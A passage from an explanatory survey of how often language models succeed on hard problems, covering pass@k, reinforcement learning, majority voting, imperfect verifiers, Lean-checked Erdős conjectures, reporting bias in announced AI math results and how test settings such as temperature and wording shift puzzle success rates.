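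Because of this uncertainty, Yue and colleagues can't show that the base model has no chance on the problems it missed, and Cai and colleagues can't show that their training created abilities from nothing. But a large enough increase in the probability of success, such as from one in a million to one in ten, would be a new ability for practical purposes, even if the base model could already produce the solution on rare occasions.

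### How much probability later methods need

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how the probability that a model gives to good answers limits what people can get out of it later. Their "coverage profile" differs from coverage in the sense used so far. They compare the model with a reference that writes good answers, and ask how often the reference writes an answer that the model is at least N times less likely to write:

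Cov_N = the chance that (reference's probability of the answer) / (model's probability of the answer) ≥ N

where the problem comes from the task and the answer from the reference. A low value is good. The ratio matters because there are countless ways to word a correct solution, so even an excellent model gives each exact wording a tiny probability. If the reference writes a particular solution with probability one in a billion and the model with probability one in 100 billion, the ratio is only 100.

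Suppose the ratio is 50 on 70% of problems, 5,000 on 20% and a million on 10%. Then Cov_N is 30% at N = 1,000 and 10% at N = 100,000. Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the best one according to a reliable checker. The paper proves that Cov_N determines, up to constant factors, how far this method falls short of the reference. A thousand samples would be enough for the first group of problems but not for most of the second or third. With a hundred thousand samples, only the third group would remain mostly unsolved.

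The theory also explains why a base model that is better at predicting text can be a worse starting point. Developers normally train a base model to predict text, which lowers the average logarithm of this ratio. Best-of-N depends on how often the ratio is very large, and that can happen more often even as the average falls. In experiments on a graph path-finding task, the average kept improving during training while the coverage profile sometimes got worse.

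The link is less certain for reinforcement learning. *The Coverage Principle* proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, but says only that some form of it "is thought to be necessary" for methods such as GRPO. Coverage should matter for GRPO, which can't reinforce a solution that never appears, as the example of a batch without successes shows.

But training differs from selection because what a model learns on one problem can help with another. In Epoch AI's ten-step example, practice on easier problems could make each step reliable enough that the model regularly solves a problem it once rarely solved, even if it never solved that problem during training. Wen and colleagues saw progress on training problems that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, though occasional successes on those problems during training could also explain the progress.

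### What changes inside the solutions

Zhang and colleagues looked for individual tokens that account for the improvement. They let the base model write each solution, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's token instead. The two differed at about 4% of positions. On the 120 AIME problems, this hybrid recovered 90% of the gain in pass@1.

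Some of the changes were easy to copy. The trained model began its solutions with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its pass rate from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the trained model's gain. The rest of the gain depended on making the right choice at the right moment. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions by a fixed rule, the pass rate fell to 4.5%.

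These results support the view that the base model already has most of the necessary skills, since it wrote 96% of the tokens. But they also suggest that a trained model's pass@k understates what training added. At k = 256, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be chance. The trained model's choices seem to have helped with problems that it no longer solved by itself, perhaps because its solutions had become too similar.

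### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, suggest why some studies find that training expands what a model can solve and others find that it doesn't. They first trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits far more common than others, and then applied GRPO. Pass@k fell during GRPO, but not in a network trained with GRPO from scratch. Concentrating training on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, but it then fell as the network became worse at recognising the common ones.

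They found a similar pattern in language models. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. The hard problems brought smaller gains overall but did the most to expand the range of problems the model could solve. Too much training on them harmed performance on the easy ones. Losses can hide the gains on a familiar task, such as school mathematics, because the model has a lot to forget. It has little to forget on an unfamiliar task, which would fit the reports about ProRL.

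The table sets out the clearest comparisons at 256 runs per problem.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Task | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yue and colleagues, 450 steps | 7 billion | Competition mathematics | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 billion | AIME | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 billion | AIME | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Cai and colleagues, with a teacher | 7 to 8 billion | AIME and MATH500 | 49.0% | 58.8% |
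| *AuXSpec* | 27 billion | Program specifications | 85.7% | 96.3% |

*AuXSpec* fits the explanation only loosely, because its model already solved most of the problems before reinforcement learning and still improved a lot. The task may matter more than the starting score.

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026. Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the results on staged training come only from models with 7 or 8 billion, those on rewording from models with 1 to 4 billion, and those on forced openings from a single model with 4 billion. A larger base model succeeds at least occasionally on more problems, so GRPO gets a training signal from more of its batches. Outsiders can't easily test whether this lets training expand the range of problems the model can solve or only makes it more reliable on those it could already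 solve sometimes, because the leading companies rarely release their models as they were before reinforcement learning.

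## Picking out the correct run when the answer is unknown

Pass@k and reinforcement learning with an answer key both require a reliable way to grade every run. Someone who brings a model an unsolved problem has no answer key. After 100 runs, they may have one correct solution and 99 wrong ones, and they can't use the correct one until they can tell which it is.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of submitting a correct answer as a product:

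P(success) = P(at least one run is correct) × P(a correct run gets selected, given that there is one)

Pass@k measures only the first factor, the chance that at least one run is correct. The second, the chance of picking a correct answer when there is one, can be small. Iyengar shows this using Brown and colleagues' runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. With enough runs, the model produces a correct answer at least once on 98% of the problems, but majority voting, which submits the most common answer, stays near 43%. That is better than a single run, which is right 27% of the time on average, but voting still picks the correct answer on fewer than half of the problems where the model has produced one.

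### Why voting loses a rare answer

Extra runs can raise coverage while making the vote more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 1% of its runs and its most common mistake in 5%. After 100 runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one is correct, but only about a 2% chance that the correct answer outnumbers that mistake. After 1,000 runs, the model has almost certainly produced the correct answer, typically about 10 times, but it has also made the mistake about 50 times, and the chance that the correct answer outnumbers the mistake is below one in a million.

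*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting lowers the chance of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Two small models answered each question at least 64 times. Voting over 64 runs was less likely to give the correct answer than a single run on 57% of the questions for a Qwen model and 66% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama.

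Those results fit together because voting pushes each question towards 0% or 100%. A question that the model gets right 30% of the time loses 30 points if the model prefers a wrong option, while one that it gets right 45% of the time gains 55 if the wrong answers are split among three options. The share of questions that lose accuracy therefore makes voting look more harmful than it is, since it counts a one-point loss the same as a 47-point loss. For someone looking for rare successes, though, those losses are what matter, because they occur where a wrong answer outvotes the correct one.

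The model's own confidence doesn't help much either. For the Qwen model, Bahuguna compared the probabilities of the chosen option and the next most likely one. Even when a run disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen option was typically at least 700 million times as likely as the runner-up. Across the whole benchmark, correct runs were slightly more likely than wrong ones to show very high confidence, but among runs on the same question there was no clear difference. High confidence can therefore help identify easier questions without identifying the right answer to a hard one. This result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, but Naskręcki saw something similar in a much stronger model, where the same doubts appeared in correct and incorrect runs.

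A more elaborate method might overrule the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates "rescues", in which the new answer corrects a mistake, from "regressions", in which it replaces a correct answer. A method with ten rescues and nine regressions raises the overall score by only one correct answer, although it found ten that the vote missed. In the paper's experiments, methods that could only choose among the existing runs often had no correct answer to choose. Coverage therefore still matters, but it only sets an upper limit on what selection can achieve.

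### A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers

A verifier that checks each answer separately can in principle find a correct answer however rare it is. But suppose the model answers correctly 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. In 10,000 runs, it would accept about 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so about five in six accepted answers would be wrong. Ten times as many runs would produce about ten times as many of both, and the ratio would stay the same.

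Iyengar gives an exact formula for a user who submits one of the accepted answers at random. If p is the success probability, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones, then a run is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). After N runs, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

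The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Runs | At least one run is correct | User submits a correct answer | User submits a wrong answer | Verifier accepts nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
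| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 17% | 83% | Almost 0% |

If the same verifier were used on an easier problem, which the model got right half the time, 95% of the accepted answers would be correct. To reach 95% when the model's success probability is 1%, the verifier could accept only about one in 1,900 wrong answers. Because the verifier has to be stricter when correct answers are rarer, a test on ordinary problems is a poor guide to how well it will pick out rare successes.

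*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined whether repeated runs could let weak models match strong ones, as many researchers then hoped. It used the unit tests in HumanEval as the verifier and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to check which accepted programs were correct. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the first set and fail the second. For some of these models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of runs could close the gap.

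They also gave each working program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each accepted program that was wrong. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even when the attempts themselves carried no penalty. Models solve the easy problems within the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be faulty. In the 1% example above, submitting nothing would be better once the penalty exceeded about a fifth of the value of a correct answer.

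Iyengar's results on the same benchmark are compatible with this, although the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar's percentages are out of all wrong programs, whereas the other study's are out of all accepted programs. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but their faults are subtler. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10%, only about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, against 12% of Vicuna-7B's. Anyone who upgrades the model therefore has to measure the verifier's error rates again.

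### Several judges with the same blind spot

Checking each answer twice helps only to the extent that the verifier's errors are independent. If they were fully independent, a wrong answer would have a 0.25% chance of passing both checks, and about 80% of the answers that passed would be correct instead of 17%. If the verifier accepted the same wrong answers both times, the share would stay at 17%.

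Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500 problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. At these rates, if 1% of all answers were correct, fewer than 2% of the accepted answers would be correct. A majority vote of nine such judgements accepted 95.5% of the correct answers and 53% of the wrong ones. The judges often made the same mistakes, with a third of the 11,015 wrong answers accepted by at least six of the eight.

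On GPQA, a majority vote of nine judgements accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judgement and slightly more correct ones. With 64 runs per question, this raised the share of correct submissions by almost five percentage points. Iyengar's rule is that extra judgements lower the share of accepted answers that are correct if they multiply the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of correct answers accepted. A small set of graded answers is enough to check whether this happens.

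Choosing the answer with the highest score is no more dependable. On MATH-500, using a combined score from many judges led to a correct answer on 86% to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% for accepting and rejecting. On GPQA, the same method led to a correct answer on only about 43% of problems, fewer than with a single judge.

Verifiers can also reject correct answers. In a test on software bugs, a verifier that judged proposed fixes lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected working fixes and the model had no second run to replace them. More runs can make up for this kind of mistake. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects nine out of ten correct ones, a 1% chance of success per run falls to 0.1%. A user then needs ten times as many runs but can trust any answer the verifier accepts.

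### FrontierMath Erdős and formal proof

A formal proof checker comes close to that ideal. FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of 68 open conjectures, uses one called Lean. A model has to write a proof of the conjecture or of its negation in Lean's programming language. Another program, Comparator, then compiles the submission in isolation. It checks that the model has proved exactly the stated conjecture from permitted axioms, and rechecks every step without relying on anything from the model's workspace.

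Bloom chose the conjectures from the 652 that were open on his website about the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. He picked only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. In the benchmark run, each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access, but could use mathematical software and search 476,000 mathematics papers.

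A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol settled none.

The score depends on a correction to Astra's costs. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and counted a solution only if it had cost less than $300 at the true prices. This removed a disproof of problem 1, which had cost $405, and lowered the score from three conjectures to two. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because Astra's budget display still showed about $140 left when it had spent $300, and Astra might have worked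 differently if the display had shown that the budget was used up.

They made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra settled five conjectures.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
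| 74 | Colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Networks with enough links to contain every tree of a given size | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Adamczewski and Bloom warn that these results "should not be read as a benchmark score". The budgets and settings varied, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. A success rate of one in three therefore combines results from different conditions. Even under fixed conditions, that rate would be compatible with a success probability anywhere from 0.8% to 91%.

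For problems 548 and 571, though, the success rate hardly matters. Each has one proof that passed the checker, and the failed attempts don't make that proof less correct. If the three attempts on problem 548 had produced ordinary written proofs, mathematicians would have had to read all three and might have disagreed about them. Because Lean checks proofs automatically, the failed attempts cost money, but nobody had to read them.

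A model that reaches the same result by different arguments is unlikely to have found it by luck. Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs of Erdős problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. But the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same.

Astra completed two to five attempts on each of another 56 conjectures, 172 attempts in total, and settled none of them. By the rule of three, its average success probability on these conjectures was probably below 2%, if we ignore that conditions varied. But five failures on a single conjecture are compatible with a success probability of up to 45%. According to Epoch AI's list of solved problems for the benchmark, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, and many of those solutions came from one release by OpenAI. So at least some of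 Astra's failures were on problems that another AI system could solve within two months.

The proof of problem 548 cost $363, but all attempts together, including the failures, cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per settled conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two solutions. That appears to be the run's cost at the intended limit. With 65 failed attempts at about $550 each, the actual cost must have been closer to $37,000. The later attempts cost over $180,000 and added only problems 548 and 571, since the benchmark run had already produced a disproof of problem 1.

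Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but the statement it proves may not match the original problem. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an existing Google collection, and an AI translated the other 18 into Lean. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI cautions that its team are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. Lean also rejects a correct idea if the model can't write it out in full. When an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. The benchmark may therefore underestimate how often Astra finds the right argument.

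### Announced discoveries and missing failures

Most claims about AI and open problems don't include the number of failures. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) said that much of the public evidence suffers from severe reporting bias because "successes are announced and failures are not". Announcements often omit the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution had already been published. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an announced solution as a numerator without a denominator, and add that nobody systematically compares models on the same problems.

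Suppose 2,000 people each ask a model to solve ten open problems, and it has a one in 10,000 chance of solving each one. On average, they will announce two solutions. Someone who makes 20 attempts with a model that succeeds 10% of the time will also announce two on average. The announcements could be identical, although the second model is 1,000 times as likely to succeed on each attempt.

Repeating the test under controlled conditions helps only if the testers publish how many attempts succeeded and failed. When Epoch AI retested the open problem that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved for Barreto and Price, three other models also solved it. The solution therefore didn't depend on one lucky conversation, but Epoch AI didn't report in its announcement how often the three models failed.

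A larger release shows how much a success rate depends on which problems and which results are counted. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal model, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%. About 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases, so full solutions make up about 6% of the problems posed. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten, which makes it hard to judge how much guidance the model received.

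*Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that finds open questions in research papers and tries to solve them. The paper also reports the total number of attempts, 3,800, which produced a few hundred solutions that the team sent to the original papers' authors. The success rate is very roughly one in ten, though "a few hundred" is imprecise and several attempts may have gone to the same question.

### What survived from 700 Erdős problems

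Google DeepMind published a much more detailed count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, its researchers gave a research system called Aletheia all 700 problems then marked as open on Bloom's website. Aletheia wrote ordinary proofs, its own AI verifier filtered them, and people graded the ones that passed.

| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
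| --- | --- | --- |
| Aletheia attempted the problem | 700 | 100% |
| The AI verifier considered the response potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
| People could grade the response as right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| The response was technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| It answered the question that Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| The solution appeared to be new | 4 | 0.6% |

Of the 200 graded responses, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Aletheia's verifier must therefore have accepted more than a fifth of the wrong responses, even if it never rejected a correct one. It still saved a great deal of work by removing 488 of the 700 responses, but anyone who announced the remaining 212 as solutions would have been wrong far more often than right.

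The next step removed 50 of the 63 technically correct responses because they solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Some problem statements had errors, and others used terms with more than one accepted meaning. Lean would also have accepted a proof of the wrong statement. Feng and colleagues point out that formal checking also can't show whether somebody has already solved the problem, and finding this out was the hardest part of their review. They had once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they and others found earlier work.

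In five of the nine other meaningful successes, Aletheia identified a published solution, and in four it seems to have found for itself a solution that already existed. Two of the four apparently new solutions settle only part of a problem, and the team's experts judged that none of the four would justify a research paper alone.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as the rate at which Aletheia proves open conjectures. The 13 include solutions found in the literature, and the 700 include problems that the website listed as open but weren't. The figures are more useful for showing how much a large total can shrink when the answers are checked. Feng and colleagues emphasised them on Tao's advice, and argue that claims that AI speeds up science should also count the hours spent on wrong answers.

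Even expert grading left some doubt. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, the most interesting of the four problems. One objected that it cited "standard comparison theorems" for an important step instead of proving it, while the other four mathematicians accepted it. They never agreed, so the paper used a solution from another run.

### One query or an expensive harness

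First Proof keeps human graders but fixes the problems and the number of submissions in advance. Its third batch, in October 2026, had ten research problems whose authors already had solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymous solutions for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work.

GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, solved seven problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a harness built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Such a harness breaks a problem into steps, calls the model many times and checks the work before submitting one answer.

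| System | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem | Solutions with adequate citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $36 | $5 | 4 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil with Astra | 9 of 10 | $1,888 | $210 | 7 of 10 |

ProofCouncil cost 52 times as much, which works out to about $930 for each additional problem solved. That is expensive compared with $5 but cheap for research mathematics. A difference of two problems out of ten could easily be luck, although ProofCouncil also led by two in the previous batch, seven to five.

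The same money would have paid for about 52 runs of Astra on every problem. Those runs might have included a correct solution to all ten, but First Proof didn't test this, and somebody would still have had to find the correct solutions among about 520 submissions. ProofCouncil had to choose a single answer to each problem itself, so its score of nine out of ten measures how often the answer it submitted was correct. Comparing that score with Astra's pass@52 would be unfair, because pass@52 counts a problem as solved if any of the 52 runs is correct, even if nobody can tell which one.

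Expert checking is also far more expensive than the runs. The thirty reviewers met for two days to grade at most 50 solutions from five systems, which is more than one working day of expert time per solution. Three hundred runs of Astra on one hard problem would cost about $1,100, but reading the 300 proofs at the same pace would take one expert over a year of working days. So for a model that succeeds once in a hundred runs, a cheap and reliable way to reject the other 99 is worth much more than a lower price per run.

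## How test conditions turn rare successes into failures or routine ones

A success probability applies only to the wording, temperature, token limit and tools that the testers used. Changing one of these can turn a puzzle that a model almost never solves into one it almost always solves. Logic puzzles show this especially well, because testers can write many new versions of them and check the answers with a short program. The best-known examples come from 2024 and 2025. Newer models do far better on many of these puzzles, but test conditions still affected scores in 2026.

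### New numbers in an old puzzle

Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too. In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues gave leading models four versions of this puzzle with different numbers, running each version at least 30 times. In 60 runs per version, GPT-4 almost never solved the version above, but it was right almost every time when Alice had one sister and four brothers.

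A tester would have reported that GPT-4's correct answers were rare after using only the four-sister version, but routine after using only the one-sister version.

The versions differ in word order as well as numbers, since two mention the sisters first and two the brothers. But word order can't fully explain the results. When the team added the sentence "Alice is female", GPT-4o solved one version of each kind almost every time and did much worse on the other two. The added sentence raised the average success rate of several models, even though the puzzle already calls Alice "she". Most models also did well on easier questions about similar families, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. They could evidently read the puzzle and do the sums, so their difficulty was in combining the steps.

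Nezhurina and colleagues put the guess rate at about 10%, because a model that can't solve the puzzle can still guess a small whole number. A low success rate may therefore reflect guessing. But failing models don't guess evenly among the possible numbers. On the four-sister version, most of them answered four, which makes a correct guess of five less likely. The team also read the responses and found that, in models with low success rates, the right number often came from wrong reasoning, so they marked those answers as wrong. One of the three prompts allowed only a final answer, so they couldn't check the reasoning there.

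Some of the differences between versions could be luck. On a harder puzzle about circles of colleagues, the success rate of OpenAI's o1-preview ranged from below 60% to above 80% across six versions. If the model had a 70% chance of success on every version and got 30 runs at each, its best and worst success rates would still typically differ by about 21 percentage points. Luck can't explain why GPT-4 went from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding.

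Later models did better. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less on a version about friends, although smaller models trained on a stronger model's solutions still varied a lot. The 2024 paper had said that all the leading models broke down, but its later journal version, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, says that most of them did.

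Questions that resembled familiar puzzles could still mislead models in 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 91% of riddles correctly in one condition but 44% in another, where the riddles contained no trick. In 68% of the trials without a trick, it reasoned as if there were one. The older GPT-4.1 had almost the same accuracy in both conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception and mostly stopped looking for tricks when there were none. OpenAI has since released several models stronger than GPT-5.4, so these figures don't describe the best models at the end of 2026.

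### Grid puzzles with 128 runs

In a logic grid puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each house in a row, what each person drinks and so on. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 of these puzzles for *ZebraLogic*, each with two to six houses and two to six attributes per house. A model got credit only if it filled in the whole grid correctly.

GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the puzzles with one run each at temperature zero. With 128 runs per puzzle and a perfect selector, which picks a correct grid whenever there is one, it solved 69.1%. That was higher than the 59.7% for o1-mini, a model trained for reasoning, and just below the 71.4% for o1-preview. Taking a majority vote over the same 128 runs gave only 37.6%.

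The gain depended heavily on puzzle size. The last column of the table shows how often at least one of 128 guesses would be correct if each guess filled in the grid at random, using each value exactly once.

| Puzzle size | Puzzles | GPT-4o, one run | GPT-4o, at least one of 128 | Blind guessing, at least one of 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 320 | 80.0% | 99.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 280 | 19.6% | 92.9% | 2% |
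| Large | 200 | 2.5% | 49.0% | Almost 0 |
| Very large | 200 | 0.5% | 7.0% | Almost 0 |

A puzzle with two houses and two attributes has only four possible grids, so one success in 128 runs on the small puzzles means very little, because guessing could produce it. GPT-4o could clearly solve most of the small puzzles, since it got 80% right on the first try. On the medium and large puzzles, guessing explains almost none of the gain from repeated runs. GPT-4o had a low but real chance of solving about half of the large puzzles, and this was almost completely hidden in single-run results.

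An ordinary user could have achieved the 69.1%, because a short program can check a grid against the clues. But they could also have given the clues to a constraint solver instead of using GPT-4o, so the result is more useful as a measurement of the model than as a way to solve puzzles.

Lin and colleagues conclude that even 128 runs can't overcome what they call the "curse of complexity". That fairly describes the very large puzzles, most of which GPT-4o never solved. But it solved one of the 200 with a single run, five with 32 runs and 14 with 128, so the number was still rising quickly when the test stopped. The comparison with the reasoning models was also slightly uneven, because the team ran o1 three times and reported its best result, 81.0%, while most other models got one run.

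### Long answers and impossible crossings

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple started a public argument about whether reasoning models can reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

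Each model got 25 runs per puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and had to write out every move. One illegal move made the run a failure. Success rates fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, typically around eight or nine disks, and the paper described this as a complete collapse.

Some of the failures were unavoidable. The first version of Apple's paper included river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that these puzzles have no solution. A model that correctly recognised this still scored zero. The revised version drops those puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

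The token limit is a weaker explanation. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so the limit made 13 disks impossible. Apple removed everything above 12. But eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens, and the models were already failing there. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short by choice, citing one model's output, which included a statement that it was stopping to avoid a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move came at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require.

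A small chance of error at each move may explain much of the collapse. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its runs, which would require about 99.3% accuracy per move if every move had the same chance of being right. The table shows the success rates that the same accuracy would give for other numbers of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Expected success probability |
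| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

With nine disks, a model this reliable would have a 43% chance of failing all 25 runs. A drop from 18% to zero can therefore happen even if the model is just as reliable on each move. The calculation is crude because it ignores a model's ability to correct itself, and it doesn't fit every result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past 100 moves with ten disks but made a mistake before move 50 with 12, so its reliability must have changed as well. The models also failed at about the same point even when the prompt contained the standard method, which a program would follow without mistakes. This supports Apple's claim that the models had trouble carrying out exact procedures.

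Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) separated some of these explanations in a replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each puzzle size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only the next few moves at a time. The model still struggled from about eight disks, so long answers weren't the only problem. On river crossings that have a solution, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four.

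The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and they repeat this until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. The model did much worse on four or five pairs with a boat for three, although those solutions are far shorter. The replication therefore shows that the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty, but not how the models Apple tested would have done on the same solvable puzzles, since Apple had tested different ones.

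### Reasoning effort

Many companies offer a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes before it answers. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) tested this setting on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, including sudoku. GPT-5.2 solved 0.33% of them without reasoning, 2.3% at low effort, 9.3% at medium, 20.7% at high and 27.0% at the highest setting.

Waugh describes this as an 81-fold improvement, but the 0.33% solved without reasoning is one puzzle out of 300. The true rate without reasoning could be from 0.008% to 1.8%, by the exact interval for one success in 300, so the improvement could be as small as 15-fold, which is still large, or far greater than 81-fold. Someone who saw only the result without reasoning might have dismissed the one solved puzzle as a fluke, but the same model solved 81 of the 300 with reasoning.

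### Temperature, seeds and hardware

In Apple's revised paper, DeepSeek-R1 failed the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi at temperature zero but solved it in 18.2% of its runs at temperature 1. On a puzzle about rearranging four blocks, it failed at temperature zero and succeeded in 44.1% of runs at temperature 1. Shojaee and colleagues were testing whether random sampling had caused the collapse, and these results are good evidence that it hadn't. They also show that testing only at temperature zero can miss a solution that appears in almost half of runs at temperature 1.

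The percentages don't match the stated 25 runs. A rate of 18.2% could be four successes in 22 runs, but 44.1% requires at least 34. The team discarded runs that didn't follow the requested format, which could explain a total below 25 but not one above 25. Publishing the counts would have avoided the problem.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how such settings affected nine small models' scores on contest mathematics. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 moved pass rates by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, the setting that discards unlikely tokens, moved them by up to 8. Running the same test on five computer clusters changed one model's score on the 2024 AIME by up to 8 points. Lower token limits also reduced scores, and models trained to follow instructions did worse when the prompt lacked their usual chat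 format.

They also repeated each test with 20 seeds, the numbers that start the random choices, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure can't be right for the AIME, because with one independent run on each of 30 problems, the standard deviation is at most the square root of 0.25/30, or about 9 points. The 15 is more likely the gap between the best and worst seeds. The paper's table gives 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points for one typical model.

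Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds on small benchmarks and tuning the temperature separately for each model. Ten seeds make averages much steadier but will usually miss a solution that appears once in 100 runs. The temperature that gives the best average may also be too low to produce rare solutions, as Chen and colleagues found with Codex.

### Tools that check each move

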